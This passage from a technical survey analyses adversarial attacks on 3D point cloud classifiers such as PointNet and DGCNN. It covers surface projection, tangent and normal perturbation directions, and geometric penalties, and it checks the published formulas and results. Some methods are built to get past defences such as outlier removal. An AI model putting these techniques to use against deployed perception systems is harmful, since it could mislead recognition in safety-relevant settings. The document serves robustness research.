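A limit on how far points move still allows them to leave the surface. With a limit of 0.05, a point can slide that far along a tabletop or rise that far above it. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) note in *PWAVEP*, a paper on defences, that the direct adaptations of FGSM and PGD had high success rates but often left conspicuous outliers detached from the object. Later attacks therefore restrict the direction of each movement as well as its length, which requires some estimate of where the surface is.

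### Projection onto a triangle mesh

The surface is known exactly when the cloud comes from a CAD model, because the program sampled each point from a particular triangle. Let $n$ be that triangle's unit normal and $t$ one of its corners. In 2019, Liu and colleagues moved each attacked point straight back to the plane of its triangle:

$$x'_i\leftarrow x'_i-\left[(x'_i-t)\cdot n\right]n$$

The clean point lies in this plane, so the formula removes the part of the displacement along the normal. On a horizontal triangle, $n$ is (0, 0, 1). If the displacement is (0.03, 0, 0.04), its dot product with $n$ is 0.04, and the projection subtracts (0, 0, 0.04) to leave (0.03, 0, 0).

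The program then clips the point to its triangle. If an edge of the triangle lies only 0.02 away in that direction, the point stops at the edge and its displacement becomes (0.02, 0, 0).

Projection reduces a step's effect on the loss more than it reduces the step's length. If the original displacement followed the gradient, the projected one is 60% as long but raises the loss by only 36% as much, according to the linear estimate. Stretching the projected displacement back to a length of 0.05 would increase the 36% to 60%.

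Liu and colleagues combined the projection with ten whole-cloud steps and a budget of 1. They also tried shortening any displacement longer than the average distance between neighbouring points, which needs no mesh. This prevents large outliers but still lets points leave the surface.

| Restriction | PointNet, 40 classes | PointNet++, 40 classes | PointNet, 16 classes | PointNet++, 16 classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
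| None | 90.1% | 96.4% | 74.2% | 92.2% |
| Displacement no longer than the average spacing | 77.0% | 91.2% | 45.2% | 70.6% |
| Projection onto the original triangle | 26.0% | 24.5% | 4.3% | 4.6% |

With projection, the attack can change only how densely the points cover each part of the surface. It still fooled both networks on about a quarter of the clouds from all 40 classes, and the networks gave the wrong labels with high confidence. But on the 16 distinctive classes it succeeded less than 5% of the time, so most of the successes on the full benchmark were probably confusions between similar classes.

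Larger budgets raised the success rate on the 40 classes only to between 30% and 40%, probably because clipping keeps each point within its own triangle. Once every point can reach any part of its triangle, a larger budget makes no difference.

If so, the result also depends on how the designer divided the 3D model's surface into triangles. A flat tabletop may consist of two large triangles, which give each point plenty of room to move, while a round leg may consist of many narrow strips. Dividing the tabletop into smaller triangles would weaken the attack without changing the shape or the network.

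### Allowing a small distance from the surface

In *Adversarial Shape Perturbations*, Liu and colleagues relaxed the constraint. Each attacked point may lie up to a distance $\tau$ from the clean surface, which limits the Hausdorff distance to that surface. If $q_i$ is the nearest point on the surface, the projection for a point farther away than $\tau$ is

$$x'_i\leftarrow q_i+\tau\,\frac{x'_i-q_i}{\lVert x'_i-q_i\rVert_2}$$

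With $\tau=0.05$, a point 0.08 above a tabletop comes down to 0.05, while a point 0.03 above it stays where it is.

This version fooled PointNet on 89.8% of clouds (up from 26.0%), PointNet++ on 98.8% (up from 24.5%) and DGCNN on 34.5%. The tolerance was not the only change, so it may not account for the whole rise.

| | 2019 version | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| Allowed distance from the surface | 0 | 0.05 |
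| Iterations | 10 | 20 |
| Surface | The CAD model's mesh | A mesh rebuilt from the clean cloud |
| Projection | To the triangle the point came from | To the nearest triangle |

The 2019 attack is not quite the special case $\tau=0$ of the later version, although Liu and colleagues describe it that way. The 2019 attack stops a point at the edge of its triangle, whereas the later version projects to the nearest triangle, so a point can cross an edge and continue on the next triangle. Running the later version with $\tau=0$ would show how much of the rise comes from the tolerance.

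A tolerance of 0.05 is also fairly loose, since a whole-cloud budget of 1, shared equally, would move each point by only 0.031. The limit therefore mainly restricts the few points with large gradients, and the rest can still roughen the surface. Liu and colleagues themselves describe the attacked clouds as noisy.

Without a surface limit, the same budget fooled PointNet on 96.9% of clouds and PointNet++ on 99.7%, though with 100 iterations instead of 20. Keeping points within 0.05 of the surface therefore lowers the attack's success rate only slightly on these networks. On DGCNN, even an unrestricted gradient attack with twice the budget succeeded only 42.0% of the time, while an attack using the Adam optimiser reached 99.6%. The low figure for DGCNN is probably due more to this particular gradient attack than to the surface limit.

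Thin parts cause trouble because the nearest surface may be the wrong one. Suppose a panel is 0.04 thick and the gradient pushes a point on the front face inward by 0.03. The back face is then 0.01 away, so projection with $\tau=0$ moves the point to the back. With $\tau=0.05$, a point can pass freely through any panel up to 0.1 thick because the panel's whole interior is within 0.05 of a face.

### Estimating the surface from the points

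A scan comes without a CAD mesh, so the attacker has to reconstruct the surface or at least estimate its orientation at each point. Liu and colleagues reconstruct it as an alpha shape. The algorithm fills the space between the points with tetrahedra, then discards every tetrahedron whose circumscribed sphere has a radius above a chosen limit. The outer faces of the remaining tetrahedra form the mesh.

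A small radius leaves holes where the points are sparse, but a large one fills real gaps, such as the space between two nearby slats of a chair. There may be no single radius that suits a scan whose density varies. Another attack from the same paper, which draws new points from the rebuilt surface, left some areas visibly bare, which Liu and colleagues attribute to the triangulation.

Sharp edges become blunt because sampled points rarely fall on them. If the closest points lie 0.025 from a right-angled edge, one on each face, a triangle that joins them passes about 0.018 inside the true edge. Where a part is thinner than the spacing between points, triangles may also connect its opposite faces.

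Attacks that need only a direction can skip the mesh and estimate a normal at each point. Huang, Dong and colleagues (2022), in *Shape-invariant 3D Adversarial Point Clouds*, compute a 3 × 3 matrix from the nearest neighbours $\mathcal{N}(x_i)$:

$$C_i=\sum_{q\in\mathcal{N}(x_i)}(q-x_i)(q-x_i)^{\top}$$

The normal is the eigenvector with the smallest eigenvalue, the direction in which the neighbours spread out least. For a point on a tabletop with four neighbours 0.05 away, one in each direction along the x and y axes, the matrix has 0.005, 0.005 and 0 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The smallest eigenvalue, 0, belongs to the vertical direction, which is the tabletop's normal.

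The method fails where the tabletop meets a vertical side panel. A point on the edge may have equally many neighbours, spread in the same way, on both faces. Its neighbours then spread out most along the edge and equally little in the two directions perpendicular to it, so the two smallest eigenvalues are equal and any direction perpendicular to the edge qualifies as the normal. One extra neighbour on either face can determine which direction the method picks, so two adjacent points on the same edge may receive normals 90 degrees apart.

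On a chair leg much thinner than the spacing of the points, a point's neighbours lie almost in a line, so the estimated normal may point around the leg instead of out of it. A step perpendicular to that normal can then move the point straight off the surface.

Using more neighbours to estimate a point's normal makes the estimate steadier on flat areas, but on small parts the neighbourhood then extends around corners or onto the opposite face. If a CAD model is available, taking the normal from each point's triangle avoids the problem.

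### Moving within the tangent plane

Huang and colleagues use these normals in an attack called SI-Adv (for "shape-invariant"), which moves each point only within its tangent plane. They rotate the coordinates at each point so that the third axis is the normal, compute the gradient in the new coordinates and set its third component to zero. After rotating back, the direction is

$$g_i^{\mathrm{tan}}=g_i-(g_i\cdot n_i)\,n_i$$

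This is the same subtraction as in the triangle projection, but Huang and colleagues apply it to the gradient before the step instead of to the displacement afterwards. The rotation is therefore optional for anyone who programs the attack. (The printed transformation adds a shift that it should subtract, so with that version it is worth checking that the third coordinate of every clean point comes out as zero.)

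A tangent plane touches a curved surface at only one point, so even a step with a perfect normal leaves it. On a sphere of radius $R$, a tangent step of length $s$ ends at a height of

$$\sqrt{R^2+s^2}-R\approx\frac{s^2}{2R}$$

For $R=0.5$ and $s=0.05$, the height is about 0.0025, or a twentieth of the step. Several shorter steps keep the point closer to the surface if the attack finds a new tangent plane after each one. The heights below are for ten steps of 0.005 that all go in the same direction around the surface.

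| Radius of the surface | One step of 0.05 | Ten steps of 0.005 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.0025 | 0.00025 |
| 0.1 | 0.012 | 0.0012 |
| 0.02 | 0.034 | 0.0055 |

When a point moves within its tangent plane, its distance from a gently curved surface is negligible compared with the spacing between points, but a single long step on a thin rod moves it well off the surface. The problem is even worse at the sharp edge of a flat face, where a point can move outward by 0.05 within its tangent plane and end up 0.05 from the object.

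Huang and colleagues acknowledge that poor normals and strong curvature can move points off the surface, and suggest smaller steps and more iterations. This helps with curvature, as the table shows, but it doesn't correct a wrong normal. Many small steps in the wrong plane can take a point as far from the surface as one large step.

SI-Adv recomputes the normals from the attacked cloud at every step, so each tangent plane follows the altered surface. Nothing pulls the points back to the original surface, so small departures can accumulate.

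Huang and colleagues ran 50 iterations with a step size of 0.007 and allowed each coordinate to change by up to 0.16. On ModelNet40, they compared the attack with PGD and with the optimisation attack of Xiang and colleagues. The table gives Chamfer distances in units of 0.0001 and Hausdorff distances in units of 0.01.

| Attack | PointNet: success | Chamfer | Hausdorff | DGCNN: success | Chamfer | Hausdorff |
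|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 100.0% | 7.00 | 3.05 | 99.4% | 16.77 | 2.40 |
| Xiang and colleagues | 99.9% | 3.25 | 2.11 | 100.0% | 10.12 | 2.46 |
| SI-Adv | 99.8% | 2.15 | 2.04 | 99.9% | 6.33 | 1.27 |

Compared with PGD, restricting the direction barely lowered SI-Adv's success rate and considerably reduced both distances. The 2019 projection reached only 26.0%, although it was also designed to move points along the surface. But SI-Adv lets points cross from one triangle to another, uses five times as many iterations and allows points to leave the surface somewhat.

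The high success rate therefore doesn't prove that sliding alone can fool PointNet on almost every cloud. Huang and colleagues measured the distance to the clean points, not to the clean surface. Projecting the finished SI-Adv clouds onto the CAD mesh and classifying them again could settle the question.

The length of $g_i^{\mathrm{tan}}$ also shows how strongly sliding each point slightly would affect the loss. Huang and colleagues ranked the points by this length and found that the top 30% for one network overlapped with the top 30% for another by 75.8% on average, compared with 30% for random choices. They used this overlap in a black-box attack. The attack takes the ranking and the directions from a network the attacker owns, then moves one point at a time in the cloud submitted to the target network. If a step forward does not lower the target's confidence in the correct label, the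 attack tries a step backward.

With DGCNN as the attacker's own network, this fooled PointNet++ on 95.8% of clouds after an average of 417 queries. SimBA, an image attack that tries random directions, needed 684 queries for 94.9%. However, each step in this comparison was 0.32 long. On a surface of radius 0.5, a tangent step of that length ends 0.094 above the surface, so the name "shape-invariant" is hard to justify here except on flat parts.

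### Moving along the normal

*Imperceptible Transfer Attack and Defense on 3D Point Cloud Classification* instead introduces ITA, an attack that moves each point only along its normal, on the grounds that this keeps the cloud's geometric properties similar. One advantage is that, on a flat surface, a small movement along the normal leaves the points' positions across the surface unchanged, so they don't bunch together. The disadvantage is that the whole movement goes into or out of the object.

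*NormalAttack* (2022) deliberately deforms the surface, because a tiny deformation can have a large effect on the network. It moves points more where the surface is strongly curved, because changes there should be harder to notice.

Tang, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Perturbation Directions for Imperceptible Adversarial Attacks on Point Clouds*, compared the normal and tangent directions with the plain gradient and found that they differ in sensitivity to curvature. Their normal-tangent attack uses either the normal or the tangent direction at each point, depending on the local curvature.

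The geometry supports choosing between tangent and normal steps according to curvature. On a flat tabletop, a tangent step doesn't change the shape, while a small movement along the normal makes a bump. Near a corner or on a thin rod, a tangent step moves the point off the surface anyway, and a slight movement in or out may be less noticeable because the surface is already uneven. But the curvature estimate depends on the same neighbours as the normal, so the choice is least reliable near corners and on thin parts, where it matters most.

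A later paper, *Imperceptible Adversarial Attacks on Point Clouds Guided by Point-to-Surface Field* (Tang, Du and colleagues, 2024), reports measurements of both SI-Adv and ITA. The results below are for ModelNet40, in units of 0.01. Every attack succeeded on all clouds. PointConv is a network that adapts the convolutions of image networks to point clouds.

| Network | Hausdorff, tangent (SI-Adv) | Hausdorff, normal (ITA) | Curvature change, tangent (SI-Adv) | Curvature change, normal (ITA) |
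|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointNet | 2.595 | 0.414 | 0.271 | 0.555 |
| DGCNN | 1.691 | 0.524 | 0.666 | 0.971 |
| PointConv | 1.784 | 0.480 | 0.576 | 1.904 |

On all three networks, tangent movement changed the curvature less than normal movement did, but it gave a larger Hausdorff distance. On a second dataset, ShapeNet Part, the curvature result held for all three networks and the Hausdorff result held for two.

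This is roughly as expected, because the Hausdorff distance to the clean points increases when points slide along the surface, even if the shape stays the same. Moving points in and out bends the surface but can leave each point close to where it started.

Neither direction is therefore better in general, and the choice of measure can favour one over the other. Comparing SI-Adv with ITA also doesn't isolate the effect of direction, because the two attacks differ in other ways. For an attack that has to keep a smooth shape, tangent steps are the better starting point, provided the steps are small and edges are handled with extra care.

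### A learned field that points to the surface

The same paper by Tang and colleagues replaces explicit normals with a neural network trained to remove noise from point clouds. The network learns a point-to-surface field $F$. At each position in space, $F$ is the gradient of the logarithm of the points' density, so it points towards the region where points are densest, which should be the surface.

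The attack starts from a random perturbation and takes a direction $d_i$ of length 1 for each point from IFGM, the repeated gradient attack. It then bends this direction towards the surface:

$$d_i\leftarrow d_i+\theta\,\lVert x'_i-x_i\rVert_2\,\frac{F(x'_i)}{\lVert F(x'_i)\rVert_2}$$

with $\theta=0.5$. Finally, it chooses how far to move along the adjusted direction, using the method from ITA, and repeats the procedure.

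On PointNet with ModelNet40, this attack changed the shapes less than SI-Adv, ITA and four other attacks on all six of the paper's measures. Tang and colleagues also ran it without the field, and with the field reversed so that it pushed points away from the surface.

| Version | Chamfer (× 0.0001) | Hausdorff (× 0.01) | L2 norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the field | 2.267 | 0.524 | 0.719 |
| Field reversed | 2.573 | 0.537 | 0.821 |
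| With the field | 1.110 | 0.358 | 0.366 |

The improvement is large and, as expected, disappears when the field points the wrong way. But the printed formula doesn't easily explain an improvement this large. For a point that has moved by 0.05, the correction has a length of 0.025, which can turn a direction vector of length 1 by at most about 1.4 degrees. The program may scale the two terms differently, so the scaling is the first thing to check when reproducing the result.

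The correction also grows with the point's distance from its starting position rather than its distance from the surface, so a point that has slid a long way along a tabletop gets a strong correction even though it is still on the tabletop. At the surface, $F$ is close to zero and unreliable, and dividing it by its own length scales it up to a unit vector.

Tang and colleagues also added the field to existing attacks. With PGD on PointNet, it cut the curvature change from 1.624 to 0.740 but lowered the Hausdorff distance only from 5.025 to 4.402, so the worst outliers largely remained. With SI-Adv, the Hausdorff distance fell from 2.595 to 1.778. The SI-Adv result fits the idea that tangent steps move points off curved surfaces and that pulling the points back helps.

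The paper's main claim is that moving points off the surface makes an attack visible, but none of the six measures is the distance to the original surface. Tang and colleagues also don't give separate results for thin parts and sharp edges, where a learned field is likely to perform poorly.

Suppose training noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ blurs two parallel faces of a panel equally. If the faces are no more than $2\sigma$ apart, their blurred densities merge into a single peak halfway between them. For $\sigma=0.02$, a field that follows this density would draw points into the middle of any panel up to 0.04 thick. Blurring also rounds off sharp edges, so the field may pull nearby points slightly inside the true edge.

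### Staying close to the original points

The simplest substitute for a surface is the clean cloud. *Adversarial Attack by Limited Point Cloud Surface Modifications* (Arya, Naderi and Kasaei, 2021) uses it in a variable step-size attack. Unlike the other attacks in this section, this one leaves the original points in place and adds up to $n$ new ones, each of which must stay within $\epsilon$ of some original point.

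1. Copy the $n$ points with the largest gradients.
2. Move the copies along their gradients. A copy with a gradient of zero takes a step in a random direction.
3. For each copy farther than $\epsilon$ from every original point, find the nearest original point and pull the copy towards it until the distance is $\epsilon$.
4. Shorten the step and repeat, for 500 iterations in total.

Suppose the nearest original point is at (0, 0, 0) on a tabletop and a copy has moved to (0.06, 0, 0.08), which is 0.1 away. With $\epsilon=0.05$, the projection moves it back to (0.03, 0, 0.04). The copy is now close to the cloud but still 0.04 above the table, whereas the triangle projection would have put it on the surface.

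The limit applies to the nearest original point, which need not be the one the copy started from. A copy can therefore travel across the whole object, from the neighbourhood of one original point to the next. The first steps have a length of 0.1, about twice the average spacing, to help the copies explore the surface and escape poor positions. Later steps are shorter so that the copies can settle. (The printed formula omits the iteration number, and without it the step would stay the same length throughout.)

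| Network and dataset | 25 points, $\epsilon$ = 0.05 | 100 points, $\epsilon$ = 0.05 | 25 points, $\epsilon$ = 0.1 | 100 points, $\epsilon$ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointNet, ModelNet40 | 36.5% | 77.6% | 88.5% | 99.5% |
| PointNet++, ModelNet40 | 21.0% | 52.5% | 56.5% | 97.0% |
| DGCNN, ModelNet40 | 12.6% | 29.3% | 28.7% | 60.0% |
| PointNet, ScanObjectNN | 59.0% | 84.7% | 95.1% | 99.4% |

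Doubling the distance helped the attack on PointNet more than quadrupling the number of points. This fits how max pooling works in plain PointNet, where an added point can raise a pooled feature but never lower it, and a point allowed farther out can usually raise it more. Arya and colleagues also observed that the added points tend to spread apart, because points close together compete for the same features.

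The shrinking step accounts for only part of the success. When Arya and colleagues used it in the Point-Attach Method, an earlier point-adding attack that they credit to Yang et al. (2021), the success rate on PointNet with 100 points and $\epsilon=0.1$ rose from 36.9% to 42.7%, still far below 99.5%.

The method uses no normals, so it avoids the errors that come from estimating them at sharp edges, and it works on scans without any reconstruction. But the allowed region is a set of overlapping balls, so it extends up to $\epsilon$ beyond the surface on both sides. On a thin panel, the balls around the two faces merge, and a point can pass from one face to the other. If a scan has a gap wider than $2\epsilon$, points cannot enter the middle of the gap, even if the real surface continues there.

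## Keeping the surface smooth and the points evenly spaced

Even if every attacked point stays close to the surface, neighbouring points can make the shape rough by moving in different directions, or leave gaps by sliding together. Preventing this requires accounting for how each point moves relative to its neighbours. No projection as simple as clipping enforces smoothness or even spacing, so many attacks add penalties for roughness and uneven spacing to the loss.

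### Penalties and hard limits

A penalty attack looks for the attacked cloud $X'$ that minimises

$$L_{\mathrm{adv}}(X')+\lambda\,D(X',X)$$

Here $L_{\mathrm{adv}}$ falls as the network moves towards a wrong label, and $D$ measures how much the shape has changed. $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. Xiang and colleagues use this form in the attack that later papers call 3D-Adv. When they move existing points, $D$ is the L2 norm of the perturbation.

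Choosing the weight is the hard part. Suppose only one point matters, and the correct class leads by $1-10s$ once that point has moved a distance $s$, so the two classes tie at 0.1. If the penalty is $\lambda s^2$, the total is smallest at these distances:

| Weight $\lambda$ | Margin loss | Cross-entropy towards the wrong class |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.05 (fails) | 0.033 (fails) |
| 50 | 0.1 | 0.06 (fails) |
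| 25 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 5 | 0.1 | 0.22 |

If the weight is too large, the point stops short of the boundary, and if it is too small, cross-entropy pushes the point more than twice as far as necessary. The attacker therefore runs the attack several times, raising the weight after a success and lowering it after a failure, and keeps the successful cloud with the smallest change. Wen and colleagues start from a weight of 2,500 and do ten runs of 500 steps, which takes 5,000 gradient computations per cloud, compared with 50 for a typical run of SI-Adv.

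PGD guarantees that every cloud it returns is within the budget, but it doesn't try to make the change smaller than the budget allows. A penalty attack tries to keep the change small but doesn't guarantee a limit, so the tester learns how far the points moved only when the attack has finished. The penalty's weight can't be read as a distance, so setting it to 2,500 doesn't specify how far the points may move. A major advantage of a penalty is that $D$ can be almost any differentiable measure. Enforcing a hard limit on curvature, for example, would require finding the nearest cloud with an acceptable curvature after every step, which is itself a difficult optimisation problem.

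Wen and colleagues present the penalty and the hard limit as equivalent, but this isn't generally true for neural networks. If the loss falls slowly at first and then steeply as the distance grows, lowering the penalty's weight can make the best distance jump from near zero to somewhere beyond the steep part. No weight gives the distances in between, although a hard limit could be set at any of them. A tester measuring a network's accuracy within a budget should therefore use a hard limit, or count a penalty attack as successful only if its result falls within the budget.

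An attack can also combine penalties with a hard limit. In *Adversarial Shape Perturbations*, Liu and colleagues penalise the Chamfer distance and the L2 norm, and also pass every coordinate's displacement through tanh, which keeps it between −1 and 1. This limit hardly restricts the attack in a unit sphere, since a point can still move from the centre to the edge. They also warn that it is unfair to directly compare attacks that search for a penalty weight with attacks that don't.

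Comparing two penalty attacks at the same weight can be just as misleading. Wen and colleagues report that the success rate of their attack, GeoA3, varies less with the weight than that of 3D-Adv. But in the printed formulas, 3D-Adv's penalty is an unsquared L2 norm, while GeoA3's distances are squared. If every point on the unit sphere moves out by 0.0156, 3D-Adv's penalty is 0.5 and GeoA3's is about 0.0005, so the same weight penalizes this change about a thousand times more in 3D-Adv.

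### Distance terms

The effect of a penalty is easiest to understand from its gradient. Let $x_{c(i)}$ be the clean point nearest to the attacked point $x'_i$. For the squared, one-way distances that Xiang and colleagues use,

$$\frac{\partial C}{\partial x'_i}=\frac{2}{N}\,(x'_i-x_{c(i)}),\qquad \frac{\partial H}{\partial x'_i}=2\,(x'_i-x_{c(i)})\ \text{ for the farthest point only}$$

The Chamfer term pulls every point towards its nearest clean point. The Hausdorff term pulls only whichever point is currently farthest from its nearest clean point, but $N$ times as hard. Neither term penalizes a point for sliding along the surface to another point's original position.

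Xiang and colleagues apply these two terms to attacks that add points. They place copies on top of existing critical points, let the optimiser move them, and discard any copies that hardly move. All their targeted attacks on PointNet succeeded this way. They also add compact clusters of points, penalising the largest distance between any two points in a cluster. These attacks succeeded in 99.3% of cases with three clusters and 78.8% with one.

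Instead of comparing attacked points only with clean ones, an attack can penalise points that drift away from their neighbours. Tsai, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Adversarial Objects against Deep Learning Models*, use the term

$$D_K=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}w_i d_i,\qquad d_i=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\|x'_i-\mathrm{NN}_j(x'_i)\|_2^2$$

where $w_i$ is 1 if $d_i$ is above a threshold and 0 otherwise. This is almost the same quantity that outlier removal uses, so the attack learns to avoid exactly what that defence looks for. The paper sets the threshold to 1.1 times the standard deviation of the $d_i$. Outlier removal adds the mean as well, and without the mean, most points in an ordinary cloud would exceed the threshold for $k$ of five or more. The penalty would then contract the whole cloud instead of catching strays, so it is worth checking which version the code uses.

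Tsai and colleagues combine this term with the Chamfer distance, using fixed weights of 3 and 5, and shorten any displacement longer than 0.1. They also cancel movements into the object or keep only the component along the surface. On PointNet++, their untargeted attacks succeeded on at least 98.75% of clouds in each of six classes.

Much of this success seems to come from uneven spacing. Tsai and colleagues rebuilt a surface from each attacked cloud and sampled points from it. For cars, 95.31% of the untargeted attacks still worked when the sampled points were close to the attacked points, but only 18.12% did when the points were chosen at random. The drop for airplanes was much smaller, from 100% to 89.38%, so some of the attacks must have changed the shape as well.

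### Curvature in GeoA3

A neighbour-distance term can miss roughness. If a tabletop has 1,024 points on a square grid, 0.05 apart, and alternate points move up and down by 0.01 in a chessboard pattern, the distance between neighbours grows only from 0.05 to 0.054. All the points still have the same $d_i$ (ignoring the edges), so none stands out. Yet the line from each point to its neighbour now slopes by about 22 degrees. Wen and colleagues indeed describe the surfaces produced by the attack of Tsai and colleagues as rugged.

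GeoA3 adds the curvature difference $D_\kappa$ to the Chamfer and Hausdorff distances:

$$D=C+0.1\,H+D_\kappa$$

The table compares the chessboard pattern with a single point that rises by 0.2. Each value includes its weight in the formula, and the curvature is calculated from four neighbours instead of GeoA3's 16.

| Change to the tabletop | Chamfer | Hausdorff | Curvature |
|---|---|---|---|
| One point rises by 0.2 | 0.00004 | 0.004 | 0.0009 |
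| Alternate points move up and down by 0.01 | 0.0002 | 0.00001 | 0.14 |

The Hausdorff term contributes most of the penalty for the stray point, and the curvature term contributes almost all of it for the rough surface. The Chamfer term adds little in either case.

Wen and colleagues found a similar pattern when they removed one term at a time. They ran targeted attacks on PointNet, using 25 objects from each of ten classes. Every version succeeded every time, so the versions differed only in how many attacks still worked after outlier removal and in the curvature measured at the worst place, where lower values mean a smoother surface.

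| Version of GeoA3 | Success after removing 1% of points | Success after removing 10% | Worst-place curvature |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three terms | 83.47% | 31.58% | 0.0968 |
| Without Chamfer | 82.17% | 30.24% | 0.1020 |
| Without Hausdorff | 24.51% | 6.60% | 0.1588 |
| Without curvature | 53.85% | 5.57% | 0.1055 |

Without the Hausdorff term, the attack depends on a few stray points, and deleting 1% of the cloud usually stops it. The curvature term matters slightly more when the defence deletes 10%, probably because it spreads the change over more points. The curvature term hardly affects the last column, which isn't surprising, since the penalty is an average over the cloud and the column measures only the worst place.

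GeoA3's loss is cross-entropy towards the target class. Replacing it with a margin loss improved the worst-place curvature from 0.0968 to 0.0819, but the success rate after removing 10% of the points fell from 31.58% to 21.16%. This fits the one-point example above, where cross-entropy with a low weight goes well past the boundary. The extra movement makes the shape less regular but the wrong label harder to undo.

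GeoA3 uses normals from the clean cloud, so it can compute them once in advance. This is stable and takes little computation, but the normals become less meaningful as the attack bends the surface further.

### Normals and topology in Topo-ADV

Topo-ADV, which Nampoothiry and colleagues published in April 2026, estimates the normals again from the attacked cloud. It uses four geometric terms with equal weight: the two-way Chamfer distance, the Laplacian measure, a curvature difference and a normal difference,

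$$D_n=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\|n'_i-n_i\|_2^2$$

where $n_i$ and $n'_i$ are the normals at point $i$ before and after the attack. The curvature term also compares each point with itself, instead of with the nearest clean point as in GeoA3.

The normal and curvature terms measure different changes. If a flat panel tilts by 10 degrees, $D_n$ is 0.03 at its points, but the curvature difference is zero because the panel is still flat. On the chessboard tabletop, the curvature changes a great deal, but $D_n$ is zero because each point's four neighbours lie symmetrically around it, which keeps the estimated normal vertical.

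Estimating a normal gives a line, and both directions along it are equally valid. If the program picks opposite directions before and after the attack, $D_n$ at that point is close to 4 even if nothing has moved. The printed formula doesn't deal with this, so the code has to make the two normals point the same way along the line before computing $D_n$.

The main novelty of Topo-ADV is a topological term based on persistent homology. Persistent homology joins points into edges, triangles and tetrahedra as a radius grows, and tracks the connected pieces, loops and enclosed hollows that form. Around the rim of a cup, for instance, a loop appears when neighbouring points join up and disappears when the radius is large enough to fill the opening. The difference between these two radii is the loop's lifetime, and long lifetimes usually belong to real features of the shape.

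Nampoothiry and colleagues turn these lifetimes into a loss with two parts. One part adds up the 50 longest lifetimes of each kind, which the attack first tries to shorten and later to lengthen. The other compares a numerical summary $\phi$ of the attacked cloud's features with that of the clean cloud:

$$L_{\mathrm{div}}=\|\phi(X')-\phi(X)\|_2^2$$

According to the paper, $L_{\mathrm{div}}$ encourages the topology to change. But the attack minimises the total loss, and $L_{\mathrm{div}}$ is smallest when the two summaries are equal, so the printed formula discourages change. A minus sign before $L_{\mathrm{div}}$ would fix this, and the program may already have one.

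The topological term doesn't seem to help fool the network. On PointNet with ModelNet40, the attack succeeded on 99.19% of clouds with the classification loss alone and 99.09% with the topological term added, a difference of two or three clouds in a test set of 2,468. The term also has a weight of only 0.001, against 10 for the classification loss and 5 for the geometric terms.

The term might still change the topology, but the evidence for this is weak. Nampoothiry and colleagues count the topology as changed if the spread of lifetimes, measured by entropy, differs at all, so moving the points at random would pass this test. They report a much larger average shift for hollows (−1.49) than for connected pieces (0.06) or loops (−0.03). However, they don't report the shifts for the same attack without the topological term, so it isn't clear that the term caused them.

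Topo-ADV also applies two hard limits after each step: it removes the part of the total displacement along the clean normal and caps each point's movement at 0.55. Unlike SI-Adv, it never updates the tangent plane, so smaller steps don't keep a point closer to a curved surface. On a surface of radius 0.5, a point that moves the full 0.55 ends 0.24 above the surface. Raising the cap from 0.55 to 1.0 increased the success rate only from 99.86% to 99.95% and left the uniformity score the same, which suggests that the penalties restrain most of the movement.

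The penalties didn't keep the curvature close to the original on every network. On DGCNN, Topo-ADV's curvature standard deviation distance was 2.85. Of the eleven attacks in the paper, only the one by Tsai and colleagues scored worse, at 3.23.

### Curvature-aware steps and frequency limits

An attack can choose steps that avoid changing the curvature instead of penalising the change afterwards. CIM, a curvature-invariant attack from 2024, takes this approach. *Rethinking Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks on Point Cloud Classification* groups it with SI-Adv as an attack that controls the direction in which points move.

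How far a tangent step ends from the surface depends on its direction. On a thin chair leg shaped like a cylinder of radius 0.02, a step of 0.01 along the leg stays exactly on the surface, but a tangent step of the same length around the leg ends 0.0024 above it because the surface curves in that direction. An attack that takes curvature into account can keep the first step and shorten the second without having to search for a penalty weight.

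GSDA, an attack from 2022, works in the graph spectral domain, which describes a change to the cloud by its frequencies. To find them, one links each point to its neighbours and asks how much a pattern of movement differs across the links. If the points move up or down by heights $h_i$, the frequency of the pattern is

$$\frac{\sum_{(i,j)}(h_i-h_j)^2}{\sum_i h_i^2}$$

where the upper sum runs over all linked pairs. Take four points linked in a ring. If they all rise together, the frequency is 0. If two neighbours rise and the other two fall, it is 2, and if the points alternate between rising and falling, it is 4. Any movement of the four points is a mixture of such basic patterns, and an attack can change or limit the amount of each one.

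The frequencies an attack should limit depend on what the cloud has to look like. Limiting high frequencies rules out the chessboard pattern and keeps the surface smooth, but lets the whole object bend. Limiting low frequencies preserves the overall shape but allows fine roughness, which may be acceptable if the cloud has to resemble a noisy scan. The Laplacian penalty in Topo-ADV is a soft limit on high frequencies, because it penalises them more heavily than low ones. A single stray point contains a broad mixture of frequencies, so limiting one band only partly suppresses it.

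### Controlling the spacing

The simplest control on spacing limits each point's displacement to the average spacing $s$ of the clean points. Liu and colleagues tested it in their first paper, alongside the triangle projection. It lowered the attack's success rate on PointNet from 90.1% to 77.0% and reduced the average perturbation norm on the 16 distinctive classes from 0.6 to 0.4.

Their printed formula, however, gives every displacement the length $s$:

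$$\delta_i\leftarrow s\,\frac{\delta_i}{\|\delta_i\|_2}$$

With $s=0.05$, a displacement of 0.2 shrinks to 0.05, as it should, but one of 0.01 grows to 0.05. The text speaks of clipping, which would shorten only the long displacements:

$$\delta_i\leftarrow \min\left(1,\ \frac{s}{\|\delta_i\|_2}\right)\delta_i$$

The reported norm suggests that the program used the second version. If about 576 points moved, as in the one-step attack, and each moved by exactly $s$, a norm of 0.4 would require an average spacing of about 0.017. That is possible for small or thin shapes, but less than a third of the spacing on a unit sphere. Anyone reproducing the 77.0% should still check this line in the paper's code.

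The clipped version still doesn't guarantee even spacing. Two neighbours 0.05 apart may each move 0.05 towards the other and swap places, or meet in the middle. On a regular grid, a limit of less than half the spacing would prevent collisions but not roughness, because the chessboard pattern makes the surface rough while moving each point by only a fifth of the spacing.

Liu and colleagues later took a different approach and replaced badly spaced points during the attack. Each of the 100 iterations works as follows:

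1. Move the points by one whole-cloud gradient step.
2. Rebuild the surface from the moved points as an alpha shape.
3. Keep the 524 points with the largest gradients where they are.
4. Remove the other 500 and place them on the new surface by farthest point sampling, so that they fill the widest gaps.

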